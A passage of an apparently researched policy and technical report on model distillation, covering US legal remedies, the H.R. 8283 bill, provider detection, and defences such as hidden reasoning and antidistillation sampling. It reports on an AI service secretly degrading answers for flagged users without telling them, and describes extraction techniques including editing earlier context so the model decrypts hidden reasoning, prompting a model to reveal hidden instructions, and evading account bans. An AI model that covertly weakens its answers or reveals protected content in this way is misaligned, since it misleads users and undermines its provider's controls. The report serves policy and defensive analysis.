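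The politics are more favourable to control this time, provided the rule is narrow. American software companies made about half their sales abroad in the 1990s, so they had a strong reason to fight the restrictions. Today's model providers want to keep distillers off their systems, but they would have reason to oppose a rule that cut off paying customers in Toronto or Berlin, as the June order did.

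A leak does less damage early in distillation than it did with encryption software, but as much at the end. According to the Council, a single copy of an encryption program taken abroad could "serve as the seed for an unlimited number of reproductions". A stolen API key gives a distiller only as many answers as it can collect before the provider notices. But once the distiller has trained a student model and published its weights, anyone can copy them as freely as Europeans copied PGP, and the provider cannot recall them by refusing the distiller further service.

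## Can the law punish the distiller instead of licensing access?

A distiller that opens accounts under false names has deceived the provider, whether or not any controlled technology crossed a border. A rule against that deception would not restrict honest foreign customers or require anyone to decide which answers are exports. Existing American law gives a provider reasonable claims over how such a distiller gained access, but much weaker claims over the training that follows. Congress's main proposal would add a public list of offenders and possible sanctions. As of early December 2026, it had apparently not become law, and the government did not seem to have listed any company for distillation.

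The claims are easiest to compare by applying them to the same facts. Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou opens 2,000 accounts under the names of invented customers in Singapore, and routes its traffic through servers in that country because the provider blocks Chinese addresses. The laboratory accepts the terms of service, pays for ten million answers about programming, and trains a student model on them.

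### Breach of contract

A contract claim needs an agreement, a breach and a loss. The leading American providers forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, and the laboratory accepted those terms each time it opened an account. American courts usually enforce online terms that a user has actively accepted. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the data company hiQ copied LinkedIn profiles and paid contractors who used fake accounts to see pages behind the login. A federal judge in California held in 2022 that both practices breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ soon agreed to a $500,000 judgment.

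Loss is harder to show because the laboratory paid the normal price for every answer. The provider would have to prove something like sales it lost to the student model. A company that buys its answers from a reseller may never have accepted the provider's terms.

Copyright law could also block a claim based on a provider's terms. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), another judge in the same court ruled that the social network X could not use its terms to stop a company from copying posts that belonged to X's users. Federal copyright law governs who may copy public text, and the judge thought X was trying to set up a private version of that law. A model provider could reply that its terms restrict training, not copying, and that using a false name is a separate wrong. That distinction seems fair, but it would be new to most courts.

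### Computer fraud after *Van Buren*

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking, covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds authorised access, and obtains information by doing so. Prosecutors used to argue that people exceeded their access whenever they broke a rule about how to use a computer. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use only for police work. Six of the nine justices held that he had not violated the Act, because the database was open to him whatever his reasons for searching it. They compared access to a gate that is either up or down. They also worried that the government's reading would make it a crime to use a pseudonym on Facebook.

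After *Van Buren*, a customer with a legitimate account almost certainly doesn't commit a computer crime by training a model on the answers. The Hangzhou laboratory is in a worse position because it evaded a block on Chinese addresses. But the Court left open whether a limit on access has to be technical or can exist only in a contract. A provider that wrote "not available in China" in its terms but blocked nobody might therefore have no limit that computer crime law recognizes.

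The provider has a stronger case once it has found and closed the distiller's accounts. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company violated the Act when it kept collecting data after Facebook had sent it a warning letter and blocked its address. Breaking the terms of use alone would not have been enough, but once Facebook had withdrawn permission, using technical tricks or a third party to get back in did not excuse Power from liability. This fits distillers that replace closed accounts with new ones from resellers. A civil claim usually requires a loss of at least $5,000 in a year. *Van Buren* suggests that this means technical harm and the cost of dealing with it, so the value of the student model probably wouldn't count.

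Prosecutors could also consider wire fraud charges, and the laboratory's payments would not necessarily protect it. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that someone who lies to get another party into a deal can be guilty of fraud even without meaning to cause a loss. Prosecutors would still have to show that the answers, or the computing service behind them, were property.

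### Reverse engineering under a false name

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A closed model's weights qualify easily. The owner must also show that someone used improper means to get the secret. The statute counts misrepresentation as improper but expressly excludes reverse engineering, and a distiller uses misrepresentation to do something close to reverse engineering.

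*Compulife Software v. Newman*, a Florida case, involved a similar combination. Anyone could get individual quotes free online from Compulife's database of life insurance prices. A hacker working for competitors used a program to request more than 43 million of them. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in 2020 that the collection could be a trade secret even though each quote was public, and that taking so many by automated means could be improper. In 2024, it upheld a judgment for Compulife on the trade secret claim.

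This case is the most useful precedent for a model provider, because the court did not require any single quote to be secret. However, the hacker took the 43 million quotes from an existing database and so copied a large part of it. The model generated the laboratory's ten million answers in response to its requests, and those answers do not reveal the weights. The provider would have to argue that the secret is the model's way of answering, which a court might well find too vague.

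Text that a provider deliberately hides, such as a full reasoning trace, is a better candidate for a trade secret claim if the distiller tricks the model into revealing it. In a comparable 2025 suit in Massachusetts, OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for doctors, accused its rival Pathway Medical of using a doctor's credentials to gain access and then prompting the model to reveal its hidden instructions.

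The same doubt applies to the sanctions IAPS suggested under the 2022 statute on trade secret theft, because officials would also have to identify the secret.

### Who owns the answers?

A provider can sue for copyright infringement only if it owns a copyright in the answers, and it probably doesn't. A federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. OpenAI and Anthropic also give customers whatever rights exist in the answers. Even if a provider did own a copyright, it would protect expression, not the methods and abilities that a student model mainly acquires.

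Copyright protects text written by people more than it protects model output. Ross Intelligence wanted to build an AI legal research tool, but Thomson Reuters, which owned a competing service, refused to license its material. Ross instead bought about 25,000 questions and answers that contractors had written with the help of Thomson Reuters' case summaries. In 2025 a federal judge in Delaware ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in more than 2,000 of the summaries and that this was not fair use, partly because Ross was building a competitor. Ross appealed. The case closely resembles distillation, except that human editors wrote the summaries. American AI companies might not want courts to narrow fair use this way anyway, since they rely on it themselves when authors sue them over training data.

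A provider that won a judgment would also have to collect it from a company whose assets are mostly in China, which is difficult but not hopeless. Engineers at the Chinese radio maker Hytera took thousands of Motorola's documents, and in 2024 an appeals court let Motorola recover for Hytera's worldwide sales because Hytera had marketed the radios at American trade shows. But no American provider seems to have sued a Chinese laboratory over distillation. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that the computer-fraud and trade-secret statutes are probably not enough against state-linked extraction on an industrial scale.

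### A new federal definition

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in the House as H.R. 8283 on 15 April 2026, avoids most of these problems by defining a wrong of its own. A "model extraction attack" is the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also do at least one of the following:

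- get round access controls, identity checks or geographic limits
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- break terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to build or improve another model

Under this definition, ownership of the answers doesn't matter, because a provider counts as the model's owner if it has contractual rights over access. The definition also covers more than distillation in the usual sense. It would probably include Zhipu's use of Claude to write tasks and judge outputs, even where Zhipu never trained on Claude's text.

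The bill does not define "capabilities." Its opening section gives weights and architectures as examples, and a black-box distiller gets neither, so a company accused of an attack could argue that it had extracted nothing the bill covers. The references to querying and outputs make that argument fairly weak, but a clearer definition would remove it.

Officials will rarely have direct proof of why someone sent a query, so the bill would let them infer the purpose from the circumstances. These include the volume and timing of the queries, their concentration on particular capabilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, and any match with another model's development timeline. A match with a development timeline is the most useful sign, because a software company fixing its own code could send queries that fit all the others without building a model.

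### The attackers list and what could follow

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, officials would have to determine which foreign companies had carried out such attacks and which had sold them accounts. They would report to Congress a month later and update the report annually for three years. A public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" would name the companies that had conducted or directed an attack in the past year, and officials could keep the list online for up to five years.

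Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* welcomes the assessment because the public debate has so far relied on disclosures by the American companies. Government findings could show how much each Chinese laboratory depends on distillation, but they would have to be better documented than the three agencies' September advisory.

A committee of government agencies would then have to vote on whether to put attackers, and affiliates connected to them by at least 50% ownership, on the Entity List. This requirement covers only attacks that take place after the first assessment is finished, so a laboratory could avoid a vote by stopping before then. The campaigns of 2025 and 2026 would not require a vote, although BIS could list the companies under its existing powers.

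The bill would also allow, but not require, the president to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to block the property of companies on which officials had made findings, including for past attacks. Just Security defends this discretion, arguing that a president who can delay a penalty, or drop it in return for better conduct, has more leverage than one who must impose it. This works only if the laboratories believe the threat, and the same article concedes that the United States has a long history of disappointing responses to Chinese intellectual property theft.

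### From State to Commerce

The committee approved the bill by 43 votes to none on 22 April, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). It adopted one change, Huizenga's *Amendment to H.R. 8283* (2026), which moved the lead role from the State Department to Commerce and kept the definition of an attack. Under the introduced text, State would have made the first assessment and kept the list, while Commerce consulted the companies and wrote the report. In the approved version, Commerce would do all of this, and the president would no longer have to act through State to impose sanctions. Since BIS is part of Commerce, one department would judge the evidence, publish the names and lead the Entity List review.

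The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that the bill would cost $35 million up to 2031, including funding for the equivalent of five full-time staff, and that very few additional people or companies would face penalties.

In June, Huizenga tried to attach the Commerce version to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress nearly always passes. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have added it as a new Division E. At the same time, a coalition letter published by the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) supported sanctions for distillation. The House passed its defence bill in July while the Senate's remained stalled, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). It isn't clear whether the House bill included Huizenga's amendment.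 In the 8 December text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), Division E covers the State Department and none of the nine divisions has the model-theft act's name, though negotiators could still have put some of its provisions in a smaller section. As a separate bill, H.R. 8283 had probably gone no further than the committee. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

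### Private terms and federal penalties

Maldonado supports the bill but objects to its reliance on terms of service. These are private contracts that vary between providers and change often, and many forbid conduct that poses little security risk. Because the bill counts a breach of these terms as an "attack", a provider could extend the reach of federal sanctions by changing its terms. Maldonado would instead require both intentional account fraud and systematic extraction.

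The bill applies to companies in China, Russia and certain other countries that officials designate, and to any foreign person anywhere who conducts a model extraction attack. That would include a graduate student in Toronto who openly repeats the s1 experiment with a closed American model whose terms forbid it.

| Case | H.R. 8283 | With Maldonado's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou laboratory with 2,000 false accounts | Covered | Covered |
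| Toronto student using a real name, in breach of the terms | Covered | Not covered |
| Chinese laboratory training on answers bought from a reseller | Probably covered | Depends on whether the reseller's fraud counts as the buyer's |
| Developer in Beijing downloading traces that someone else published | Probably not covered, because it sends no queries | Not covered |
| American company distilling an American rival | Not covered | Not covered |

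The bill's supporters answer that it protects legitimate research. FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) points out that distillation with the owner's approval stays lawful, and argues that penalties must make attacks cost more than they yield. But the owner gives or withholds approval through the same terms of service, so that exception doesn't help the student in Toronto.

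In practice, officials have little reason to pursue students, and neither an Entity List entry nor a sanction would be automatic. The public list is less flexible, because officials would have to name everyone their assessment identified. The condition about terms may also be worth keeping, because a large laboratory could have a foreign subsidiary buy access openly under its real name, and there would then be no account fraud to punish under Maldonado's definition. Limiting that condition to large-scale querying might address both concerns.

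Maldonado's second objection is that officials would probably rely on what AI companies told them, and that the bill sets no standard of proof for putting someone on the list and no procedure for getting off it. She proposes publishing a summary of the evidence for each entry. The September advisory is a good argument for her proposal, since outsiders could spot the mismatched dates in its account of DeepSeek only because the agencies had publicly named the teacher models.

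### The White House, NIST and Treasury

The administration acted before Congress did, but it has mostly issued warnings. On 23 April, the day after the committee vote, Kratsios signed a memorandum, NSTM-4. Just Security quotes its finding that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". Kratsios promised to share information with American companies, help them coordinate their defences, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable, but the memorandum imposed no penalties. The next day the State Department reportedly told diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

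Treasury Secretary Bessent went further on 21 July, threatening sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". Fedasiuk thinks the US government already has the legal powers it needs, and should use them against industrial-scale fraud rather than distillation itself. He thinks a ban on distillation would be unenforceable, because anyone who can see a model's answers can turn them into training data.

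In October, members of both parties proposed a more modest bill, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, would produce guidance on countering distillation. The guidance could help a provider recognise the Hangzhou laboratory, but the bill would not punish anyone.

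### Informational materials

Sanctions under the 1977 emergency-powers law have a limit that matters for AI. Since 1988, Congress has barred presidents from using that law to restrict, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials", such as publications, films and artworks. The limit doesn't protect certain exports that other laws control. Two federal judges relied partly on the limit in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. It would presumably also apply to H.R. 8283, which would have the president act under the same law and makes no exception to it.

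Treasury could still freeze Moonshot's American assets or forbid Americans from paying it. It could probably also forbid providers from answering Moonshot's prompts. Treasury's sanctions rules generally don't protect material that was not "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, and a model generates each answer only after it receives the prompt.

Published weights are harder to restrict in this way. Kimi K3 already exists, and an American company can download it without paying anyone. If Treasury sanctioned Moonshot and tried to stop the download, the American company could argue that it was importing informational materials. The law is unsettled on whether a file of numbers that people cannot read counts as information in this sense, a question much like whether object code is speech. If a court accepted the argument, Treasury could still punish Moonshot financially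 but could not keep the student model out of the United States.

### Zhipu was already on the list

BIS added Zhipu, one of the accused companies, to the Entity List in January 2025, more than a year before Anthropic published its first figures. The reason was Zhipu's help in modernising China's military, not distillation. In a joint report of 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party mention the listing. They also recommend that the government "impose costs on illicit extraction", which suggests they thought it had not yet done enough. Five days earlier, Hansen was calling for Entity List action against the laboratories involved.

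The listing did not keep Zhipu away from American models. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu took place in June and July 2026, about a year and a half after BIS listed the company. That is unsurprising if most API answers aren't controlled exports.

Zhipu's campaign is a poor test of whether the threat of being put on the Entity List would deter other companies, because Zhipu had already lost what a listing takes away. Moonshot would have more to lose, because it rents advanced American chips abroad. But the November rule on overseas data centres already restricts access to those chips, so a new listing would now be a weaker threat than it was in the spring.

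## Can a provider detect and hinder distillation while it is happening?

Sanctions and lawsuits punish a distiller only after it has collected its answers, and only if someone has identified it. The provider can act sooner because it sees the queries as they arrive. It can detect large campaigns, mainly by noticing that many accounts belong together, and it can withhold the reasoning that makes answers useful for training. It can also change the answers so that a model trained on them learns less. This has worked in small experiments, but a distiller that chooses its training examples carefully recovers much of the lost performance. Honest customers who are wrongly suspected also get worse answers.

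### One prompt, sent ten thousand times

In February 2026, Anthropic published an approximate version of a prompt that distillers had sent to Claude. It tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with "complete and transparent reasoning". Any consultant might write such a prompt, but this one was suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times, through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

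Even requests that look more like model training have innocent uses. *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, lists several methods that distillers use, such as having a model grade answers, criticise a chain of reasoning or generate synthetic data. It warns that honest customers use them too. For example, an examination board that has a model mark essays and explain each mark sends much the same queries as DeepSeek did when it used Claude as a grader.

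Providers therefore look for patterns across many requests and accounts. Each of the signs below has a plausible innocent explanation. They come from Anthropic and the September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, including details in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and a CyberInsider summary.

| Sign | What the provider sees | Who else might produce it |
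|---|---|---|
| Repeated structure | Thousands of prompts built on one template | An insurer running the same task on every claim |
| Narrow focus | Thousands to millions of queries on a single topic | A software company fixing its own code |
| Linked accounts | Similar registration details, shared payment methods, synchronised timing | An employer buying accounts for its staff |
| Network data | One account in use from many internet addresses | A travelling employee, or a small team sharing a login |
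| Use out of proportion to the subscription | A new account that hits its limit at once and runs day and night | A programmer who leaves an automated agent running |

The last sign matters because distillers buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, so a plan meant for one person carries a company's traffic. The agencies say this practice saves money.

Distillers spread their queries over many accounts so that none stands out, but this can make the accounts resemble one another. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, as if someone were load balancing across them. Moonshot was harder to spot because it used several types of account and several routes to Claude.

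### Why most alarms could be false

Distillers are rare among a provider's customers, so even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time. As an illustration, suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, about the number in Anthropic's February account. The other figures here are invented. The provider's detector flags 95% of the fraudulent accounts and, by mistake, 0.5% of the honest ones:

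24,000 × 0.95 = 22,800 correct flags

9,976,000 × 0.005 ≈ 49,900 false flags

22,800 ÷ (22,800 + 49,900) ≈ 31%

About seven in ten flagged accounts belong to honest customers. Catching every fraudulent account would raise the share of correct flags only to 32%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would raise it to 82%. A provider therefore gains far more from reducing false alarms than from catching the remaining distillers.

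A provider can make fewer mistakes by linking accounts. Suppose every account belongs to a group of ten that share a payment method or an employer, and each group is either entirely fraudulent or entirely honest. If the provider acts only when its detector flags at least three accounts in a group, it would catch practically all 2,400 fraudulent groups. If false alarms on honest accounts are independent, the chance of three or more in one group is about 1 in 68,000, so the provider would wrongly act against only about 15 of the 997,600 honest groups.

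| Rule | Fraudulent accounts caught | Honest accounts caught | Share that are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each account alone | 22,800 | 49,900 | 31% |
| Judge groups, with independent false alarms | about 24,000 | about 150 | 99% |
| Judge groups, with false alarms that hit whole groups | about 24,000 | about 49,900 | 32% |

The last row shows how much the benefit of linking accounts depends on the detector's errors being independent. Ten colleagues at a software company do similar work, so a detector that mistakes one of them for a distiller will probably mistake others too. If it always flagged all ten or none, linking their accounts would bring almost no improvement. Real customers fall somewhere between this case and full independence. A provider would do best to link accounts by evidence that has little to do with the content of their work, such as payment records.

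Resellers also make distillation harder to detect and block. Anthropic found one proxy network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation with unrelated customers' requests. A provider that linked those accounts would correctly identify the network, but banning them would also cut off people who only wanted cheap access to Claude.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the provider responds. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that distillers most often exploited. An identity check might take a wrongly suspected student a few minutes, whereas a ban could halt a small company's product.

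A campaign that uses several providers may look ordinary to each of them. The agencies therefore want model developers, cloud platforms and API resellers to compare records, and Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud companies. But SecureWorld points out that the advisory does not specify who would organise this or how the law would protect the companies taking part. Legal protection matters because competitors that exchange information can face antitrust claims.

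### Hiding the reasoning

Providers can also limit what every customer sees, without having to identify distillers. Several hide their models' reasoning traces or show only a summary. Summaries serve honest users less well than full traces. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that compressing a trace can introduce false statements and obscure steps that a reader needs in order to trust the result.

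Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning instead. The API returns it in "thinking blocks" that the customer can't read. The customer's software sends these blocks back with the rest of the conversation at each turn, so Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. But Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that someone who edited the part of the conversation that came before a block could get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it.

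The API now returns an error if anything that came before a thinking block has changed since Claude produced the block. The check covers the earlier messages, the list of tools and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. On four models, including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to all accounts.

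Honest developers also edit conversations. A program that works on a task for hours may replace old messages with a summary to save space, add reminders, or change the tools available to the model. Programs that do this may now fail until developers rewrite them. Developers can have the API drop the affected thinking blocks instead, but Claude then continues without its earlier reasoning and may generate many more tokens, which the customer pays for. Anthropic has released test versions of features that summarise old messages and change tools without triggering the check. Anthropic also says that leaving conversations unedited lets the API reuse earlier processing, which lowers costs and response times.

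Some models now accept a thinking block only from the account that created it or a linked account. This makes it harder for distillers to continue their collected conversations from new accounts after a ban.

These checks avoid false alarms because they treat distillers and honest customers alike, but they create some extra work for every developer whose software edits conversations. They also protect only the hidden reasoning. A provider can't hide the code or tool calls that a customer is paying for, and those make up much of an agent's trajectory. DeepSeek also got around hidden reasoning by asking Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Anthropic has built a detector for such requests, but it could flag honest customers.

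### Answers that teach less

A provider could leave the text visible but make it worse training material. Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, does this while the teacher model is writing. Allouah and colleagues express the idea as:

q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · exp(−λ · v(x, y))

Here p is the teacher's normal probability of giving answer y to prompt x, and q is the probability after the change. v measures how much training on that answer would help a student, and λ sets the strength of the defence. The provider doesn't know which student the distiller will train, so it estimates v with a small stand-in model. The provider calculates which direction the stand-in's weights would have to move for it to do better on a test task, then checks whether training on the answer would move them that way.

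The method adjusts one token at a time. Suppose the teacher has a 60% chance of starting its next step with "Convert" and a 40% chance of starting with "Okay". If "Convert" has a value of 1 to a student, "Okay" has a value of 0 and λ is 1, the chance of "Convert" falls to about 36%. Over a long solution, many such shifts produce text that still reaches the right answer most of the time but is less useful for training a student.

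Allouah and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K (primary school word problems) and MATH (harder contest problems), using a teacher with 7 billion parameters and a student with 3 billion. They also tested their own defence, Product-of-Experts, which needs less computation and blends the teacher's probabilities with the stand-in's. Blending suppresses text to which the teacher assigns a high probability and the stand-in a low one, and a student should learn most from such text.

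They trained two kinds of student on each set of answers. The passive student weighted every answer equally. The adaptive student gave more weight to answers that seemed likely to improve its performance, and very little to garbled ones.

| Test and defence | Teacher accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
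| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowers the passive student's accuracy by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only 5, about as much as the teacher loses. Each answer would also take the provider almost three times as long to generate. Product-of-Experts does slightly better and takes less computing time, but the adaptive student still learns most of what it would have without the defence.

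The adaptive student used only the answers it already had, without further queries or rewriting, so a well-funded distiller could presumably recover more. Careful selection of training data is also normal practice, as in the s1 experiment, so a passive student is a poor stand-in for a serious competitor.

Altered text can also be easy to spot. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where antidistillation sampling left the final answer correct but filled the reasoning with meaningless fragments or switched languages partway through. Such reasoning is useless to a customer who wants to check it, and a distiller could discard it. Dao and colleagues instead train the defence into a small add-on to the teacher, so they don't need to run a stand-in model for every answer. Hartman and colleagues delete a few influential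 sentences from each finished trace, mostly ones where the model plans or checks its work, because missing sentences are harder to notice than nonsense.

### Rewriting the trace

The most impressive results come from rewriting the teacher's reasoning after the teacher has finished generating it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a second model rewrite each trace to make it less useful for training while preserving its meaning and its correct answer. To find a good instruction for that model, they had another model propose candidates, trained stand-in student models on the text each candidate produced, and used the results to guide the next proposals.

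Students trained on the rewritten traces scored below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, in one case about 61 points lower than after training on the original traces. More capable students lost more accuracy. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH because the second model corrected some of the teacher's mistakes.

A leading provider protecting its best model probably wouldn't get that last benefit, because it has no stronger model to correct it. In the experiment, the teacher had 7 billion parameters and the rewriting model had 120 billion. Rewriting every long answer would also add delay and expense.

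It isn't clear how well rewriting resists a determined distiller. Ma and colleagues found that paraphrasing the traces and giving more weight to their most informative steps both made the student worse. But Allouah and colleagues found signs of the same gap between passive and adaptive students when they examined trace rewriting, and sometimes a significant loss of quality in the traces. Ma and colleagues tested only students that imitate text, so their results don't show what happens when a distiller uses the teacher to grade answers or write tasks.

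All these experiments used small models and mostly short problems with known answers. A provider can't assume the same methods would protect a frontier model doing hours of programming, where a slightly misleading explanation could waste a day of an honest customer's work.

### Altering answers in secret

A provider can limit the harm to honest customers by altering answers only for suspected distillers. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) presents a defence designed to do this. When a detector flags a user, the provider adjusts the model's internal activity to change its writing style. The model might use dense jargon or try a wrong approach before correcting itself. The style varies between requests, so the distiller can't easily learn to remove it.

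Ngo and Chattopadhyay argue that a provider that feeds distillers bad data should keep this secret. A banned distiller knows it has been detected and can open another account, while one that suspects nothing keeps paying for bad data and discovers the problem only after training a model on it. But they assume that the provider already has a working detector, and they did not test one.

Anthropic had tried secret degradation in June 2026, though not against distillation. The system card for Fable 5, a technical document published with the model, described new limits on requests for help with "frontier LLM development", such as designing the systems that train large models. Users would not see these limits, according to the passage quoted by Willison (2026). Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes some of the methods, including modifying the user's prompt and steering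 the model's internal activity. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

The hidden limits applied to people asking Claude how to build a competing model, rather than to people collecting its answers to train one. The system card lists distillation attempts among the cases where the user sees a notice, which contradicts WinBuzzer's description of the hidden limits as a defence against distillation.

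The objections to secretly weakening answers would also apply if providers did it to hinder distillation. The policy analyst Dean Ball called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade research help without telling the user, and said it could silently damage work, including his own. Researchers who compare models were also worried, because a deliberately weakened answer looks like an ordinary failure. Nathan Lambert, who is sceptical about distillation's importance, told Fortune that losing access to leading models in such an underhand way was "appalling". The measure affected a small share of traffic but fell heavily on people doing this kind of research.

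Within two days Anthropic apologised, saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It made the limits visible by sending flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notifying the user each time. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms as a result. WinBuzzer notes that visible limits also show people where the detector intervenes, which makes the detector easier to work around. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restrictions altogether.

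Three months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI advised providers to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers, without telling them, so that they gain less. SecureWorld describes the suggested changes as shallower reasoning, different but correct lines of reasoning, and variations in style. CyberInsider adds that providers could send suspicious requests to weaker models, and that the advice concerns activity providers have identified with high confidence. Providers would tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about the changes.

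The agencies justify this by saying that Chinese companies automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one. A visible notice would trigger that switch, while a hidden change might go unnoticed for weeks. However, the agencies also say these companies have sophisticated systems for checking whether a provider has tampered with its answers. Secrecy may therefore work best against less capable distillers and only briefly delay the ones that most worry the US government.

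The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) objects that the provider would be acting on suspicion, and that every false alarm would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way to know. In the illustration above, a provider that judged accounts one at a time would secretly degrade service for about 49,900 honest customers. If it linked accounts well and its errors were independent, the number could be closer to 150. The exception for researchers would help only those the provider recognised, and it would not recognise a doctoral student testing models through a personal account.

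Keeping a change secret is easier to defend when the change does little harm to honest customers. A correct solution in an unusual style is an annoyance, but shallower reasoning could leave a bug in a hospital's software. Secrecy would also make it harder for the provider to learn that it had flagged an honest customer by mistake. Customers who see a notice can complain, which helps the provider measure how often its detector is wrong, but without a notice they will probably conclude that the model isn't very good.

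## Can distillation be proved from the finished model?

A provider's records can show that certain accounts sent suspicious prompts, but not what happened to the answers. To penalise a company for distillation, officials or a court would also want evidence that the company trained a model on those answers, and the provider cannot see into the company's data centre. The finished model is the one piece of evidence that outsiders can examine, especially if its developer publishes the weights. Researchers have devised tests that can sometimes identify the teacher model whose text a developer used, but none of these tests can show how the developer got the text.

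### Names, habits and copied phrases

A model that calls itself Claude may have learned to do so from Claude's answers, but people post those answers all over the web. A model trained on web pages that include many answers from OpenAI models, as DeepSeek's V3 was, could call itself ChatGPT even if its developer had never queried an OpenAI model.

Writing habits are also weak evidence. Rawat and colleagues found that Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct divided all 200 mathematical solutions into numbered steps with headings, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in 66 of 200. A student can pick up such habits, but a distiller can suppress them by asking the teacher for a different format. Word-for-word copying isn't reliable evidence either. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2026) points out that models often fail to reproduce text from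 their training data and sometimes produce passages that were never in it.

Systematically measuring the overlap between a student's phrases and a teacher's doesn't help much. Rawat and colleagues compared the phrases of their 19 successfully distilled students with those of four candidate teachers. The comparison identified the right teacher for 9 students, including all seven distilled from Llama but none of the six distilled from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model.

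### Using an earlier checkpoint as a baseline

A more promising measure is how well the student predicts each candidate teacher's text, though it works badly on its own because some teachers write text that any model can predict. The tester has every candidate answer the same public prompts, then computes the student's loss on the answers, which is lower when the student gives their tokens higher probabilities. In the same experiment, choosing the teacher whose answers gave the lowest loss identified the right one for only 2 of the 19 students, fewer than expected from random guessing.

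Rawat and colleagues therefore subtract the loss under a reference model, which is usually an earlier checkpoint from the student's own family:

f = −(loss under the student − loss under the reference)

The score f measures how much better the student has become at predicting a teacher's text since the earlier checkpoint. Suppose a tester has two candidate teachers and gets these invented losses:

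| | Teacher A | Teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss under the student | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Loss under the earlier checkpoint | 0.62 | 1.30 |
| Score f | 0.02 | 0.40 |

The student's typical probability for each of B's tokens has risen from about 27% at the earlier checkpoint to 41%, which suggests that the developer trained it on B's answers in between. Raw loss alone would point to A, because the student predicts A's text better than B's. But the earlier checkpoint predicted A's text almost as well, probably because A's writing is simple.

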